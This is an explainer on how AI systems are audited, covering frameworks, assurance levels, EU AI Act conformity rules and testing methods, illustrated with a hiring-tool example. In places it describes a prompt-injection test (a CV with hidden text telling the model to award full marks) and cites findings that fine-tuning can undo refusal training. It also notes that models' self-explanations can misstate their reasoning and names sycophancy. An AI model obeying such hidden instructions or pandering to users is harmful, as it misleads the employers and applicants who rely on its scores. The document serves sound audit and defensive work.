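# Auditing AI systems: frameworks, methods and the limits of checklists and one-time reviews

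## What is an AI audit, and what does it mean for a system to keep learning?

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, that uses evidence to assess it against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. People want AI audits for roughly the same reason investors want audited accounts. An employer buying a screening tool, or a regulator deciding whether to allow one, must rely on something they can't easily inspect. The auditee, meaning the organisation under examination, may be a small software vendor or one of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. In either case, the system can change after the audit, and much of the argument about AI auditing concerns such changes.

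AI auditing takes its vocabulary from accountancy, but its early methods came from social science. Researchers measured discrimination by sending matched pairs of people, alike except in race or sex, to the same landlords and employers and comparing the responses. For a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan instead answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés, and those with white-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks. In the 2010s academics and journalists applied this approach to software, working from outside and usually without the company's help. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) recounts how the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, and found racial bias against defendants of colour. The company that sold COMPAS replied that its scores were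 equally predictive for black and white defendants. Both could be right, because they measured fairness differently and nobody had agreed beforehand which measure to use.

### The parts of an audit

Suppose an employer uses a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool's vendor built it around a language model that the vendor rents from a large AI company. For each applicant, the tool sends the model the CV, the job description and a page of instructions, and the model returns a score from 0 to 100. The tool then lists the applicants from highest score to lowest, and recruiters draw up a shortlist from the top.

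An auditor needs a more specific subject than "Is the tool fair to women?" provides. The subject might be one vendor's tool, in the version and with the settings that a particular employer uses, over a given month. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the general handbook from the International Organization for Standardization, counts the period covered as part of an audit's scope. The subject can also be the company behind the software. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) draws on researcher Jakob Mökander's distinction between technology-oriented audits, which look at a system's properties and capabilities, and process audits, which look at how the company governs itself and manages quality.

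The audit criterion is the requirement against which the auditor judges the evidence. It can come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the company's own policy. In the ranking tool example, the criterion is that women must reach the shortlist at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men, a rule of thumb in US employment law.

ISO defines audit evidence as verifiable information that is relevant to the criterion. Suppose the month's logs show that 1,000 men and 800 women applied, and that 200 of the men and 136 of the women were shortlisted. The rates are 20% and 17%, and 17 divided by 20 is 0.85, which is above the minimum of 0.8. An auditor can seldom examine everything, though. Because audits have limited time and money, ISO expects most evidence to come from samples, and it closely links how much confidence a conclusion deserves to how well the auditor sampled.

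The auditor's task depends on who produced the 0.85. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), its edition of the international standard for assurance work outside historical financial accounts, distinguishes attestation engagements, in which someone else does the measuring and the auditor checks the result, from direct engagements, in which the auditor does the measuring. If the vendor supplies the figure, the auditor has to establish that the logs are complete and that no weeks with poor results were left out.

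A finding is the result on one point, and the conclusion is the auditor's overall judgment based on all the findings. Under the accountants' standard, the conclusion is meant to raise the confidence of the "intended users" other than the party responsible for the subject. Here the vendor is the responsible party, so the intended users are the employer and perhaps a regulator or a rejected applicant. They may need different information. For example, a woman who applied to the engineering department can learn very little about that department from a company-wide ratio of 0.85.

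### Evaluation, certification and risk assessment

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the leading developers, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses properties of a system or the organisation running it, and "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. Both are assessments. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party works systematically from evidence to assure somebody else. Running 500 test CVs through the ranking tool and plotting the scores is an evaluation. It becomes part of an audit when someone independent checks the results against a criterion and reports to people who will rely on the findings.

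Certification goes a step further: an independent body attests that a product or an organisation meets a standard, normally after auditing it. The certificate covers only what the standard covers. ISO/IEC (2025), for instance, set requirements for the bodies that certify AI management systems, the policies and processes by which a company governs its AI. A vendor could hold such a certificate and still sell a tool that fails the four-fifths test, since nobody need have run that test. (Accreditation sits one level up again. It is a check on the certifiers and testers themselves, as the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) explains.)

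A risk assessment considers what could go wrong in future and has no pass mark. The vendor's staff might ask whether the tool could penalise career breaks, leak CVs or embarrass a customer. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes risk assessment as a way to identify a range of potential risks, and an earlier UK government blog post (2021) says that such open-ended work depends on judgement and does not strictly require independence. The same post classes a "bias audit" as risk assessment, so one done by the vendor's own engineers would qualify there, whereas ISO includes independence in its definition of an audit. The categories also overlap in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), which allows for an audit within a risk or impact assessment.

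### Who does the auditing

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. In a first-party, or internal, audit, the organisation examines itself or hires someone to do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, the auditor has an interest in the organisation, typically as a customer. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent body such as a certification firm or a regulator. For the ranking tool, the vendor's compliance department would conduct the first-party audit, the employer would conduct the second-party audit to check its supplier, and an outside firm with no stake in the sale would conduct the third-party audit.

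Internal auditors can see the code and the records, but Verma and colleagues report that outsiders do not regard their work as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. ISO asks internal auditors to be independent of the activity they examine, but only "if practicable", and accepts that in a small firm it may not be. By contrast, the auditee may not give outside auditors access to the data they need.

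"Third-party" is also used loosely. Kim and colleagues apply it to anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Taken literally, their definition would include the vendor's own compliance department, which ISO would call first-party.

### Two meanings of assurance

Assurance here mainly means the justified confidence that an audit gives to people who rely on its conclusion, but usage varies. The UK government uses "assurance" for the whole process of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system is trustworthy, which makes bias audits and compliance audits techniques within it. Kim and colleagues distinguish the two terms differently. In their usage, an audit examines outcomes, mostly after deployment and in a punitive spirit, whereas assurance also covers the process that led to those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life and is meant to improve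 the system.

They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for both. Brundage and colleagues, for example, propose audits that cover governance records, staff interviews and systems that a company uses only internally. The choice of word matters little, but someone comparing two reports should check what each auditor examined before drawing conclusions from the titles.

### How sure, and over what period

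Accountants recognise two levels of assurance, which differ in how much risk the auditor accepts of passing a materially false claim. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce that risk to an acceptably low level and then gives an opinion, such as that the tool met the four-fifths criterion in March. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests the claim is materially wrong. ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), a note on sustainability reporting from Kenya's accountancy institute, calls these the positive and negative forms of conclusion.

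An auditor's statement that "nothing came to our attention" is much weaker than the clean bill of health most people probably take it for, because an auditor who looks at less will notice less. Still, the international standard requires even limited work to raise the reader's confidence by an amount that is clearly more than inconsequential.

For frontier developers Brundage and colleagues propose four levels in place of two:

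- At the first, auditors spend a few weeks on one system, with access to several model versions and a little non-public information.
- The second takes months and adds internal documents, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring.
- The third is a multi-year engagement with access to the models' internals and authority to examine any area of concern.
- The fourth aims to catch a company that is actively deceiving its auditors.

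They regard the top two as not yet feasible. A high level does not by itself mean that the auditee did well, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

How sure an auditor is differs from how much time the evidence covers. SOC 2 reports illustrate differences in the time covered. Companies that run software services for others commission these reports to show customers how they handle data. Accountants write them using criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report describes the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report covers a period, usually six to twelve months, according to the accounting publisher Wolters Kluwer (2022).

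A Type 2 report involves a harder test because it covers a longer period. On a single date, an auditor can judge a control's design, meaning whether it would do its job if people followed it. A Type 2 report must cover both design and operating effectiveness, meaning whether the control worked over the period. It must also describe the auditor's tests and their results, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a table that outside witnesses attached to a written statement and that the US Department of Labor hosts on its website. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a typical test in which the auditor samples employees who left during the period and confirms that the company revoked their access.

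Suppose the ranking tool has a control that requires a recruiter to read the CV of anyone who scored within five points of the cut-off before the employer rejects them. On 1 March, an auditor can study the rule, confirm that the software flags the right CVs, and conclude that the control is well designed. To find out whether recruiters read those CVs in a busy September or just clicked through, an auditor would need to sample September's rejections. A point-in-time audit can't establish this, because its evidence describes the system on one date or over one short test. A Type 2 examination could show whether recruiters followed the rule during the months it covers. Its evidence would still be about the past, though, and none of the five SOC 2 categories concerns fairness between men and women.

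### What can change after the review

Many deployed AI models do not keep learning from the inputs they process. A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output, and in many products those numbers stay fixed while the model is in service. A CV-screening model with fixed weights applies the same weights to the ten-thousandth CV as to the first. Under the OECD's definition of an AI system, which Kim and colleagues adopt, systems vary in their "adaptiveness after deployment", so a system whose weights stay fixed can still fit the definition.

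Yet the tool around a frozen model may behave quite differently by the summer. For an auditor, then, a learning system is any AI system whose behaviour can change after review, whether through retraining, model updates, stored memory or changed components. What surrounds the system can shift as well. In the case of the ranking tool:

- The weights change if the vendor retrains the model, say on last year's hires, and the new weights may absorb whatever preferences last year's recruiters had.
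- The underlying model changes if the AI company that rents it out substitutes a newer version. The vendor may not have chosen the moment.
- Instructions and tools change when the vendor adds a line about valuing "recent experience", which bears on anyone back from parental leave, or lets the model search the web for applicants.
- Stored memory builds up if the tool keeps notes on the candidates whom recruiters liked and adds them to later requests. Scores move although the weights do not.
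- Input data changes when applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots, or when the employer advertises in a new country. Drift is the usual term for a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that alters a system's performance.
- Users change how they work with the list.

Brundage and colleagues give a longer list of settings that can change while the model stays the same, including output filters, the databases it draws on, personalisation for each user, and the rules that route each request to one of several models. Routing can differ between groups of users or times of day, so two applicants might be assessed by different models. They also warn that, even if nothing changes later, an audit can go wrong because the auditor tests a staging copy and assumes it matches the system in service.

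Changes in how people use a tool are easy to overlook, because nobody edits the tool itself. Suppose that by September the recruiters are short of time and shortlist 100 people instead of 336. The same people apply and get the same scores as in March. But if 66 of the 100 are men and 34 are women, the selection rates are 6.6% for men and 4.25% for women. The ratio is 0.64, so the tool that passed in March now fails.

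Many changes, such as a redesigned results page or a ratio that slips from 0.85 to 0.84, do not affect the auditor's conclusion. A material change is one that would alter that conclusion, and the size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it is material. Brundage and colleagues count switching on one tool or relaxing one filter threshold among the "seemingly modest" changes that can materially alter the risk. A change can also be material without any edit to the software, as with the recruiters' shorter list.

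## Which auditing frameworks have been published, and what do they ask for?

An auditor hired to examine the ranking tool would find many published frameworks. Several describe how a company should manage its AI rather than how to carry out an audit, and auditors borrow them as criteria. Others set out audit steps for a particular reader, such as a company's own staff or a national audit office. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, determines whether an outsider has to examine a system at all.

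### Following a system through its life

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, published an early procedure in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). They wrote it for a company's internal auditors to use before a product launches, and the criteria come from the company's own ethical principles. The name, SMACTR, stands for five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. If the ranking tool's vendor followed it, the audit would go roughly like this:

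- During scoping, the auditors read the product plan, ask what the tool is for and whom it could hurt, and write an assessment of its likely social impact. They might record that a low score can cost somebody a job.
- Mapping means finding out who built which part and interviewing them. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a technique from safety engineering: they list the ways each part could fail and rank the failures by how likely and how serious they are.
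- For artifact collection, they work through a checklist of documents that the engineers should have produced, including a datasheet describing the training data and a model card describing the model's intended uses and measured performance.
- In testing, the auditors try the tool themselves, concentrating on the failures they ranked highest. They might submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break.
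- Reflection is where they compare the results with the company's principles, agree a plan for fixing problems and write a summary report. The documents go into a permanent file, an idea that Raji and colleagues took from the medical device industry.

Managers then decide whether to launch. The order of the stages means that the auditors work out which failures would matter before anyone runs a test. But the company wrote the principles and employs the auditors, who share its interest in shipping the product. Raji and colleagues also illustrated the procedure with invented cases, including a photo booth that detects smiles, so the paper doesn't show what SMACTR would find in a real company.

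SMACTR fits a company that builds its whole product, but the ranking tool's vendor rents its language model from someone else. *Auditing large language models* (Jakob Mökander and colleagues, 2023) addresses that arrangement by dividing the work into three layers. A governance audit examines the company that makes the model, including how it assigns responsibility and records its development decisions. A model audit examines the language model itself, after its initial training and before release, for properties such as robustness and truthfulness. An application audit examines a product built on the model, including whether its purpose is lawful and suits the model, and how it affects people once they use it.

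The findings of each audit are meant to inform the others. Suppose the model's auditors find that it rates fluent but empty prose too generously. An auditor of the ranking tool would then know to test whether it ranks polished CVs above those of better-qualified candidates, and could send the result back to the model's developer. Mökander and colleagues argue that no layer is enough alone, which seems right, since a model that does well in general tests can still rank engineers badly. However, the layers belong to different companies. The vendor's auditor can ask for the AI company's model audit, but can't force the company to share it without a contract or law.

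### What public and internal auditors look for

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies on behalf of Congress, published an AI accountability framework in 2021. Its 31 practices cover governance, data, performance and monitoring, and each comes with questions for the agency and procedures for the auditor. Under monitoring, for instance, an agency should decide in advance how much drift it will accept and keep records of what it found and corrected.

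GAO lets each agency set its own limit. If a government department used the ranking tool and had set a minimum selection ratio of 0.8, the auditor would look for that limit, then for measurements of the ratio, then for evidence that someone acted when it fell. If the department had never set a limit, the auditor would report that as the finding.

The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK first published their guide, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, in 2020. It lists risks and audit questions for each part of a machine learning project, from its aims and data to the model in daily use. It is more technical than GAO's framework. Auditors can start with documents and interviews, but the guide also covers reading the code and rebuilding all or part of the model so that auditors can check the agency's reported results for themselves. Rebuilding a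 model takes specialist staff, which many audit offices lack.

The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, revised its AI framework in 2024. The framework distinguishes the roles of the board, which provides oversight, managers and their risk staff, and internal auditors, who examine the work of both. It covers organisations that buy AI as well as those that build it. For the employer in the ranking example, a sensible internal audit would start by identifying where the company uses AI, since the recruitment department may have bought the tool without telling anyone else. The auditors would then check whether someone is responsible for the risk and whether the controls work.

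An internal auditor can also advise managers before anything goes wrong, which is useful to the employer. But an internal audit gives a rejected applicant little to rely on, because the report normally goes to the managers and the board.

### Management standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary guidance with four functions. "Govern" covers policies and accountability, "map" covers the setting and possible harms, "measure" covers testing and tracking, and "manage" covers the organisation's response to the risks it has found. The framework doesn't prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, and the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that it has no direct certification path.

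So an auditor can't check a vendor's statement that it "follows NIST" without knowing which of the framework's outcomes the vendor adopted and what it promised to do about each. Even then, the auditor can only check the vendor against its own version of the framework.

A company can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023. The company must set an AI policy and objectives, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its performance, audit itself and correct what it finds. An annex lists controls, and the company states which apply and justifies leaving out the rest.

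An accredited certifier audits the AI management system in two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Stage 1 covers the system's documents and design, and Stage 2 covers how well it works in operation. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for certifiers, adds AI-specific requirements to the general rules for certification bodies, such as what their auditors must know and how much time an audit needs. The US accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba, so the firms that issued the earliest certificates could not have been checked against the final version of ISO/IEC 42006.

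None of this certifies how a model behaves, because the certifier checks only whether the company manages its AI as the standard requires. Suppose the ranking tool's vendor sets a written target of 0.7 for women's selection ratio, puts a manager in charge, measures the ratio every quarter and records a result of 0.72. The certifier finds an objective, an owner, measurements and records, all in order, and treats the 0.72 as evidence that the vendor took the measurement. A careful auditor might ask why the target is below the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule, and the vendor would have to justify the target but not necessarily change it.

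A management system can cover dozens of products, and the auditor checks only a sample of them, which may not include the ranking tool. If the vendor later switches to a new language model, the certificate stays in force as long as the company handles the switch properly. The certificate bears on whether anyone at the vendor would notice the ratio falling to 0.64 and act on it, which is useful to know about a supplier, but it doesn't show what the ratio is.

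### Outside assurance

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam and colleagues, 2024) proposes the criterion audit, an independent, external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a "normative framework", such as a law or a standard. Each criterion must be specific enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from obtainable evidence. For example, "The tool treats women fairly" would be too vague, but an auditor could check whether "The vendor calculated selection rates by sex from the past year's applications".

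Lam and colleagues also require public criteria, standardised training and accreditation for auditors, and publication of at least some of the results. They allow the auditee to pay for the audit, provided there are strict safeguards against conflicts of interest.

The auditor first scopes the audit, using a questionnaire or interview to understand the system. The auditee then submits documents to show that it meets each criterion. The auditor reviews them, asks for more if they fall short, and verifies the evidence before reporting. As in the accountants' standard, the auditor may either run the tests or check tests that the auditee has run. Lam and colleagues think that running the tests guards better against rubber-stamping, but that checking the auditee's tests is more efficient for a large company with its own audit team.

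Lam and colleagues' case for publication draws on the accounting scholar Michael Power, who described a "regress of mistrust". If the public can't see how an auditor reached a conclusion, it has to trust the auditor instead of the company, and someone will soon want the auditor audited. Publication won't stop this by itself, but it lets outsiders challenge the result. The weakness of a criterion audit is that it depends on the law behind it, so a narrow law produces a narrow audit however well the auditor does the work. Lam and colleagues, who have carried out such audits under New York City's law on hiring software, want a narrow scope because it makes audits comparable.

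Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University set five design requirements for a broader form of third-party assurance. It should examine both the development process and its outcomes, cover every stage of a system's life and everyone involved, give assessors clear instructions, recommend specific improvements, and come with evidence that it is usable and effective. They support the last requirement by citing an earlier review, co-written by one of them, which found that about two-thirds of responsible-AI tools lacked even suggestive evidence that they work in practice.

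In their prototype, the assessor identifies the people responsible for the system, from its leaders to its end-users and the communities it affects. The assessor interviews them, collects data, code and documents, and grades each part of the work on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". The report then gives the whole system one of four ratings. The lowest means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge, which is sensible to disclose. But some of the finer grades depend heavily on the assessor's judgment. For example, "intermediate" and "industry-leading" teams have both planned how the system will fit into existing work and won approval, but the intermediate team has "some room for improvement".

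Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four people. The firm had already abandoned the tool. The interviews suggested this was because leaders had pushed for the project to show that the business was doing something with AI, and the team hadn't properly consulted the tool's intended users. The other system, still in testing, was a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency, where they interviewed seven people. One end-user there wanted to know how the model would affect people seeking housing but had no way to find out.

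These are real problems, and a test of the model's accuracy might have missed all of them. But the researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system. They therefore did not test the half of the framework that examines outcomes, although their first design requirement was to examine process and outcomes together.

They also interviewed six experts in assurance, auditing or governance, after giving each a ten-minute presentation. Most thought the framework comprehensive and usable. Three expected errors, partly because different assessors would judge the same facts differently, and one found the framework less suited to general-purpose AI. Another could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Six interviews with people recruited largely through the researchers' contacts can't establish that the framework works,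 and Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory. The objection about willingness is still hard to dismiss, because it came from someone with experience with such organisations.

Companies may be more willing to be audited when customers ask for a certificate. In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2, announced a joint offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, the start-up's own certification, and includes quarterly retesting. Desai has a stake in the offering because she runs Schellman, the first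 audit firm that AIUC accredited.

AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. An audit firm checks the vendor's policies, processes and operational controls (BSI, the British certification company, offers this part), and AIUC tests how the agent behaves. Schellman says these tests use thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents. For the ranking tool, a scenario might be a CV with hidden text telling the model to award 100 points. A SOC 2 examination wouldn't ordinarily cover this kind of attack, known as prompt injection.

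An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, but Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a vendor's guide, says it stays valid only with technical tests at least every three months. Surveillance under ISO/IEC 42001 is yearly. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also notes that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society, and that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses what to submit. A buyer therefore needs to know which agent, model version and tools the auditors examined.

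The SOC 2 half of the offering may also change soon. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports that the AICPA has published a draft revision of the criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027.

### Who checks high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes requirements on "high-risk" systems, and a provider must show that its system meets them before putting it on the market. The Act calls this a conformity assessment. In some cases the provider, normally the company that developed the system, may do it alone. In others it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated for the work. The European Commission's *Article 43*, part of its online guide to the Act, gives the rules:

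- For most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists, including employment, education, credit and critical infrastructure, the provider assesses itself and no notified body takes part. The ranking tool belongs here.
- For biometric systems, the provider may choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards or, where relevant, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body. If the police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes that role.
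- For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added. Whether an outsider takes part depends on that law.

Providers of biometric systems can't choose self-assessment if no harmonised standards exist and the Commission hasn't issued common specifications. If standards are late, more biometric systems will therefore need outside assessment, while vendors of hiring tools assess their own systems whether or not standards exist. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

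The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the Commission's page still shows the earlier wording of Article 43. The main division appears to remain. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has a new list of the kinds of system for which a notified body can seek designation. The list covers regulated products and biometrics but not hiring. The law also makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for outside assessments of certain systems, including those that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. Notified bodies will do these assessments on the Commission's behalf.

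The same law delayed the requirements for the listed uses, and providers' duties to comply with them, until 2 December 2027. National Law Review gives the previous date as 2 August 2026 and confirms that employment is among the uses affected. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The EU attributed the delay partly to late standards and partly to member states' slowness in setting up their assessment arrangements. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the requirements only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

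As of December 2026, no vendor has to complete this assessment for a hiring tool yet. When one does, it will check its own quality management system and technical documents, and confirm that its development process matches them. Lam and colleagues would class that as self-assessment. It can be thorough, and the vendor faces fines if it gets it wrong, but it isn't an independent audit.

### Where the frameworks agree and where they conflict

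| Framework | Subject | Criteria | Required evidence | Auditor | Frequency | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMACTR | A product before launch | The company's own principles | Design documents, interviews, tests | Internal auditors | Before launch | Internal report and plan for fixes |
| Three-layer model | Developer, model and application | Different for each layer | Governance records, model tests, effects on users | Independent outsiders | Model audit before release; others vary | Linked audit reports |
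| GAO framework | A public agency's AI system | 31 practices | Documents, interviews, monitoring records | Government auditors or other assessors | Not fixed | Findings and recommendations |
| National audit offices' guide | A public body's machine learning system | Law, the project's aims, good practice | Documents, interviews, code, sometimes a rebuilt model | Public auditors | Not fixed | Audit report |
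| Institute of Internal Auditors' framework | An organisation's use of AI | Policies, laws and chosen standards | Records, interviews, tests of controls | Internal auditors | Set by the audit plan | Report to managers and the board |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | An organisation's handling of AI risk | Voluntary outcomes, no pass mark | None fixed for an audit | None required | Ongoing use by the organisation | No certificate |
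| ISO/IEC 42001 | An AI management system | The standard and the applicable controls | Policies, records, interviews | Certifier, subject to ISO/IEC 42006 | Three-year cycle, yearly surveillance | Certificate |
| Criterion audit | One system | Public criteria drawn from a law or standard | Verified documents or the auditor's own tests | Independent, accredited outsider | Depends on the law or standard | Pass or fail, partly public |
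| Carnegie Mellon prototype | A system and the process behind it | The researchers' scale of good practice | Interviews, data, code, documents | Third-party experts | Ideally after each stage of development | Overall rating and recommendations |
| AIUC-1 | An agent that the vendor selects | More than 50 controls | Documents, operational records, adversarial tests | Audit firm for controls, AIUC for behaviour | Yearly audit, quarterly tests | 12-month certificate |
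| EU AI Act | A high-risk system | The Act's requirements | Technical documents, quality management system | Provider or notified body | Before sale, and after a substantial modification | Declaration of conformity, plus a certificate if a notified body takes part |

Under nearly all of these frameworks, auditors are supposed to examine the model and also find out who is responsible, how the developers chose their data and what happens after launch. They rely heavily on documents and interviews, partly because companies can supply those without opening the model to inspection. Kim and colleagues cite a study that found auditors settling on the EU AI Act and the NIST framework as reference points, though they consider both too broad to grade a system against.

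The sharpest disagreement is over whether an auditor should help the company improve. Two of the experts Kim and colleagues interviewed wanted a continuing partnership, in which the assessor supports the company until its practices improve. Lam and colleagues list banning auditors from selling other services to the organizations they audit as one way to protect independence. Both positions are reasonable, but it is difficult for one firm to satisfy both, because an assessor who helps a vendor redesign its bias tests will later be judging partly her own work.

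The frameworks also differ in who decides what counts as good enough. Under SMACTR and ISO/IEC 42001, the company largely decides. In a criterion audit, whoever wrote the law or standard decides, and in the Carnegie Mellon prototype the researchers drew up the scale. The ratings also measure different things. Kim and colleagues rate the system under review, whereas the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for frontier developers describe how sure the auditor can be.

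The frameworks also differ on how long a result should last. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is valid for three years and an AIUC-1 certificate for one. The European standards body ETSI has published a specification, TS 104 008, for assessing AI systems continuously. In SMACTR, the main decision comes before the ranking tool is launched and scores any real applicants.

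## How does an auditor test an AI system?

Most of the frameworks specify what an auditor should cover but leave the choice of tests to her. Suppose the employer hires an outside auditor to examine the ranking tool, which the vendor claims "treats men and women fairly and resists manipulation". She can't test that claim as worded, so she has to turn it into criteria she can measure. She also has to get enough access to measure them, choose which cases to look at, run the tests and work out how far chance could explain the results. She then has to report enough of this for a reader to judge her conclusion.

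### From a claim to a criterion

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) breaks a testable claim into the thing under test, its expected behaviour, the conditions, and the acceptable result. The paper is about robustness, a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. Its example is an image classifier that must keep a stated accuracy after someone adds a stated amount of random noise to the pictures. A classifier that passes this test may still fail in fog, which needs a separate test.

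The vendor's claim might become two criteria:

- For each job the employer advertised between January and March, women reached the shortlist at no less than four-fifths of the men's rate.
- When a CV contains hidden instructions to the model, its score rises by no more than two points out of 100 in at least 99% of attempts.

The choice of criterion can determine the result before testing begins. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, report that AVOIR, a fairness-checking tool, confirmed both sides' claims in the dispute over the COMPAS reoffending score, each under that side's definition of fairness. An auditor who picks one definition should therefore explain why.

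An auditor should also check the criterion's legal standing. The four-fifths benchmark comes from guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) plans to rescind. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gives January 2027 as the planned effective date, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines wouldn't change the law, which prohibits hiring practices that disproportionately exclude a group unless the employer can justify them. An auditor can still use 0.8 as a benchmark, but she shouldn't present it as the line between legal and illegal hiring.

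### What each kind of access allows

The tests an auditor can run depend on the access the vendor gives her. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's inner workings, and white-box access adds all of them and lets her fine-tune the model, which means training it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the company built the system and uses it. An auditor can have this information without access to the model's inner workings, and vice versa.

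| Access | What the auditor can use | What it can help her find |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Unequal selection rates, and failures that her test inputs happen to trigger |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word | How close the model came to a different answer, and weak points that those probabilities point to |
| White-box | Weights, activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes), gradients (how small changes would alter the output) and fine-tuning | Inputs designed to cause failures, abilities that safety training suppressed, and what information the model represents internally |
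| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents, internal test results and help from staff | Flawed data, risky shortcuts in development, and problems the company already knew about |

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit. There are so many possible inputs that an auditor has to guess which ones matter. She can prove that a failure exists by finding it, but no finite number of queries can rule failures out without further assumptions. She also can't examine the system's parts separately. If hidden instructions don't affect the ranking tool's output, a filter may have removed them before they reached the model, and the auditor wouldn't know that the model would have followed them. A developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't solve these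 problems, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached the answer.

White-box access lets an auditor get around some of these limits. She can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, including strings of gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to try. She can also fine-tune the model to find out what it could do if somebody removed its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid this.

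An auditor can also study what the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to the user's views. An auditor could read thousands of conversations and still miss it. But if a separate program couldn't predict from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, she would have stronger evidence that the model doesn't tailor its answers to the user's politics. The same method could test whether the ranking tool's model represents an applicant's sex. A negative result would be reassuring, but a positive one would be harder to interpret, since a model can represent something without using it in the score. These techniques are imperfect, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, and large models remain difficult to analyze thoroughly.

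Documents and training data can reveal problems that an auditor would miss by querying a model or examining its activations. Researchers who inspected widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. If documents showed that the ranking tool's vendor had trained it on the judgments of a dozen recruiters from one city, the auditor would know which biases to look for. The developer's staff can also save her a lot of time, because fine-tuning a model properly may depend on settings that took them months to work out.

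Black-box testing still has advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of access and evidence, treats it as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that it lets the auditor observe the actual system's behaviour without needing to know how the model works. A question about selection rates can be answered from outputs, so white-box access would add little. White-box access is more useful when the auditor wants to rule out something rare or concealed.

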